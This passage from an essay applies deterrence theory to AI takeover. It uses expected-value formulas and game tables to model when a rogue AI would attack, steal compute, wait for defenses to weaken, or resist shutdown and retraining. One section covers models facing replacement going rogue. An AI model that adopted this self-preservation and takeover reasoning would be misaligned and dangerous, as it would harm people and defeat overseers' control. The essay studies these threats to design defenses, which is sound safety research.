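Suppose an AI values a successful attack at *B*, a failed attempt at *F* and not attacking at *S*. If its chance of success is *p*, an attack is worth *pB* + (1 − *p*)*F* on average. The AI does better by attacking when that exceeds *S*, which happens when

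*p* > (*S* − *F*) ÷ (*B* − *F*).

Denial lowers *p*. Punishment lowers *F*, which raises the chance of success the AI needs. The table sets *B* at 1.

| Situation | Not attacking (*S*) | Failed attempt (*F*) | Attacks if its chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-placed AI that would lose everything by failing | 0.6 | 0 | 60% |
| Well-placed AI that would keep most of what it has | 0.6 | 0.5 | 20% |
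| Well-placed AI that would lose one copy of many | 0.6 | 0.59 | 2.4% |
| AI whose developer will soon replace it | 0.05 | 0 | 5% |
| AI whose developer will delete it whatever it does | 0 | 0 | Any chance at all |

If an attacker has ten independent routes, each with a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 40 percent. That would be too low for the AI in the first row to attack, but high enough for all the others.

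### An AI with a lot to lose

Buterin claims that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. The first row supports him. Consensus-1, the AI in *AI 2027*, is in an even better position, since it already runs most of the world when it attacks. If not attacking were worth 0.95 to it, a 10 percent risk of losing everything would deter it.

A strong defense deters an AI only if a partly failed attack leaves it worse off. If Consensus-1 killed half of humanity and kept its factories and robots, it might be nearly as well off as before, and then a 20 percent chance of complete success could justify the attack. Survivors would need some way to take away what it had, for example by cutting the power to its data centers. Buterin's condition that Consensus-1 must not control every local authority therefore matters for two reasons. Those authorities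 have to install the defenses, and they could also impose such losses after a failed attack.

This response would not need to be as fast as an interception. If air filters kept most people alive, the survivors might have weeks to find the attacker and agree on what to do, so delays from oversight would do less harm. They would still have to act eventually, because a well-placed AI that could try again after every failure, losing one copy each time, would have little reason to hold back.

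Another difficulty for Buterin is that an AI in a strong position usually also has a good chance of success. An AI that runs the factories and advises the generals has more to lose than one hiding on stolen servers, but it is also harder to stop. At *S* = 0.6, defenders have to keep such an AI's chance of success below 60 percent, which may be harder than keeping a weak AI's chance below 5 percent.

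### An AI that is running out of time

In a post for the Existential Risk Observatory, Otto and SammyDMartin quote the Oxford researcher Toby Ord as saying that a model facing replacement within months may have to go rogue as soon as it has any chance of winning. The idea comes from Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, and Ord agrees with it in part. Ord says that earlier arguments for a patient AI assumed it would stay the same entity for a long time. A model scrapped after a few months may get only one short opportunity, if it is enough of an agent to form such a plan.

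Wiblin imagines an AI attacking with a 1-in-10,000 chance of success. With *F* = 0, attacking at those odds makes sense only if not attacking is worth less than 0.0001 to the AI. A model might value not attacking that little if it had strange goals that no later model will share. If it cared about something its successors will probably also pursue, such as curing diseases, not attacking would be worth more than that, because it could leave the work to them.

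Ord adds that a short-lived model might want something smaller, such as controlling its laboratory for two weeks to give itself higher rewards. Defenses built to prevent a global takeover would do little to discourage that.

The two also discuss an accidental form of denial. If the first superhuman models are very expensive to run, the world may not have enough computing power for the number of copies a rebellion would need, and Wiblin thinks a model would probably realize this. The protection would fade as the models became cheaper to run.

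Defenders may be unable to deter a desperate AI, but one with poor odds is the easiest to defeat. Wiblin thinks a failed attempt would change people's attitudes to AI, especially if the model's reasoning was on record. Ord is less sure, because people might find a feeble attempt cute or conclude from a successful defense that the defenses will always work.

### What the AI has to know and believe

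A hidden defense may stop an attack, but it can't discourage an AI that doesn't know about it. Mazarr's review found that deterrence depends on what the attacker perceives, regardless of the defender's real strength. But publicizing the defense also helps the attacker plan.

Some defenses lose little when people reveal them. An attacker who learns that every office has air filters is no better able to get a pathogen through them, though they might choose one that spreads by touch. A software company can safely publish a proof that its sandbox is secure, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. A power company shouldn't reveal where its sensors are, but it could announce how many simulated intrusions they caught. Similarly, an air force can let an enemy count its shelters without showing which ones contain aircraft. *Beyond deterrence* argues that states can demonstrate a defense through exercises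 more easily than they can prove they are willing to punish.

Deterrence also requires the AI to judge its chances well. Mazarr gives the example of Japan in 1941, which convinced itself that it could win a war against the United States. An AI with a true chance of 5 percent that believes it has 65 percent will attack even from a good position. It will probably fail, but it may do a lot of damage first.

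More AIs mean more opportunities for such a mistake. If 100 different models could each attack, and each has a 2 percent chance of badly overrating itself, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. This assumes their errors are independent, but models with similar training might all judge correctly or all make the same mistake.

Finally, deterrence works only if the AI weighs outcomes. A model trying only to finish a task, like those that broke into Hugging Face, may never compare attacking with leaving the target alone. If it doesn't, a defense can only block the attack.

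### Waiting for defenses to weaken

A strong defense can give a patient AI a reason to wait. Suppose the AI has a 30 percent chance of a successful attack today but expects an 80 percent chance in ten years, because it thinks governments will neglect their defenses as the United States neglected its medical stockpile. If it has a 50 percent chance of still being able to attack then, waiting gives it a 40 percent chance of success overall (0.5 × 0.8), so it waits. People gain ten years, but the defense can keep deterring the AI after that only if they maintain it.

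Now suppose the AI learns of a hardening program that will reduce its later chance to 10 percent. Waiting is then worth only 0.05, so the AI does better by attacking at once. A program that would make everyone safer when complete can therefore prompt an earlier attack, while people are still building it. Defenders can reduce this danger by finishing quickly and by starting while AIs are too weak to have a 30 percent chance of doing anything serious.

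Wars between states suggest that building defenses could provoke an attack. The World Economic Forum's *The keys to preventing conflict between countries* (2018) reports that aggression comes more often from desperation about growing threats than from opportunism, and that a defender should leave its adversary a way out. Mazarr similarly found that preparations meant to deter can convince the other side that an attack is coming. Air filters and corrected software are less threatening than missiles because nobody can attack with them, and people already have ordinary reasons to install them. But the builders' intentions may not matter to an AI that is about to lose its opportunity to attack.

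### Terrorists, hijackers and hackers

Terrorism is a useful comparison because a suicide bomber has no punishment to fear after the attack but still wants the bomb to reach its target. *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, Swan's review of a book on deterrence, compares deterrence by denial to putting a camera and an anti-theft device in a car. They don't have to be perfect to discourage a thief, but a highly motivated one may try anyway, and others will look for an easier car.

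American airports began screening all passengers in January 1973, and hijackings of American aircraft fell from about 30 in 1972 to a handful in 1973. The drop suggests that denial can deter, but punishment also became more likely that February, when Cuba, a favorite destination of hijackers, agreed to prosecute them or send them back. Metal detectors also pushed some terrorists toward kidnapping.

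Such a switch, which criminologists call displacement, can still help the defender. Suppose an AI values a takeover at 1 and has a 20 percent chance of achieving it, while it values stealing computing power at 0.3 and has an 80 percent chance of succeeding. If failure is worth nothing, the takeover attempt is worth 0.2 on average and the theft 0.24, so the AI chooses theft. Most people would much rather face a theft, unless the AI used the stolen computing power to prepare for a takeover. But if hardened software leads the AI to use a pathogen instead, the defense may have made things worse.

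The evidence from computer networks is thinner. The Ukrainian power company that hindered its intruder may have escaped the 2015 blackout for that reason, but the attackers still hit three others. Researchers can rarely show that a defense deterred an attack, because an attack that somebody decided against usually leaves no record. Case studies of Israeli and Japanese missile defenses have been criticized for describing the defenses without showing that enemies gave up attacks because of them.

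Borghard and Lonergan (2023), in *Deterrence by denial in cyberspace*, think denial is a better model for cyber deterrence than nuclear-style punishment. But they want to achieve it mainly through "counter-cyber operations" rather than better defenses alone. If that means disrupting attackers on their own networks, the constraint gap would return, because a defender AI would again have to identify the attacker and get legal authority. People could, however, begin such operations before an attack.

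### Giving the AI something to lose

Defenders can also try to raise *S*, so that an AI has more to gain from peace. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, much as corporations can. They model the conflict as a game in which "attack" by people includes shutting an AI down or retraining it:

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
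|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

These numbers are based on offense having the advantage, which hardening could change. Suppose hardening cut the AIs' gain from a one-sided attack from 5,000 to 2,500. The AIs would then prefer to leave people alone if people left them alone too. But people would still gain by shutting the AIs down. The AIs should expect that and fight back, since doing so would get them 1,000 instead of nothing. If the other numbers stay the same, hardening alone doesn't end the conflict in this model.

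A simple right not to face deletion would not reliably help either. In one version of the game, it gives AIs 1,500 for obeying people, more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and leaves people with 3,500. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement is stable. People would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. But if people left the AIs alone, the AIs would do better by attacking. AIs might also doubt that people would keep a promise that requires them to give up so much.

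Trade is different because both sides gain from it. People might offer computing power in exchange for a cancer cure, and each deal would give both sides more reason to protect future deals. If this raised *S* for the AI facing replacement from 0.05 to 0.3, defenders could deter it by keeping its chance of success below 30 percent instead of 5 percent. Owning property would also give the AI something that a court could take away, so punishment might begin to work. Salib and Goldstein think AIs must have these rights before the law can impose duties on them.

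However, the payment could backfire. If the extra computing power raised the AI's chance of success from 10 to 35 percent, the AI would still attack. Salib and Goldstein also restrict their argument to AIs of moderate power, roughly human-level with wide margins on either side, because a much stronger AI might need nothing from people. A model that its developer replaces in three months has little time to trade. The developer might give it a stake in peace by promising to keep a copy and run it again later. This would cost little, but the model would have to trust the promise.

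Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply deterrence to the governments that build AI, which do have territory and data centers to lose. They expect that if a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals will sabotage the effort, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It works partly by denial, since a government has less reason to start a project that its rivals will wreck before it succeeds. Their proposal to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from rogue actors also works partly by denial. Both measures might prevent somebody from building a rogue AI, but they would do little to deter one that already existed. An AI inside a project that seemed likely to be sabotaged might even have more reason to escape early.

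MAIM also conflicts with hardening. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, through cyberattacks or other means, rivals could deter them only by threatening ballistic missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Yet developers need much of the same security to keep a model from being stolen or escaping. Astral Codex Ten's plan would ease this conflict by using a treaty and inspectors to reassure rival governments.
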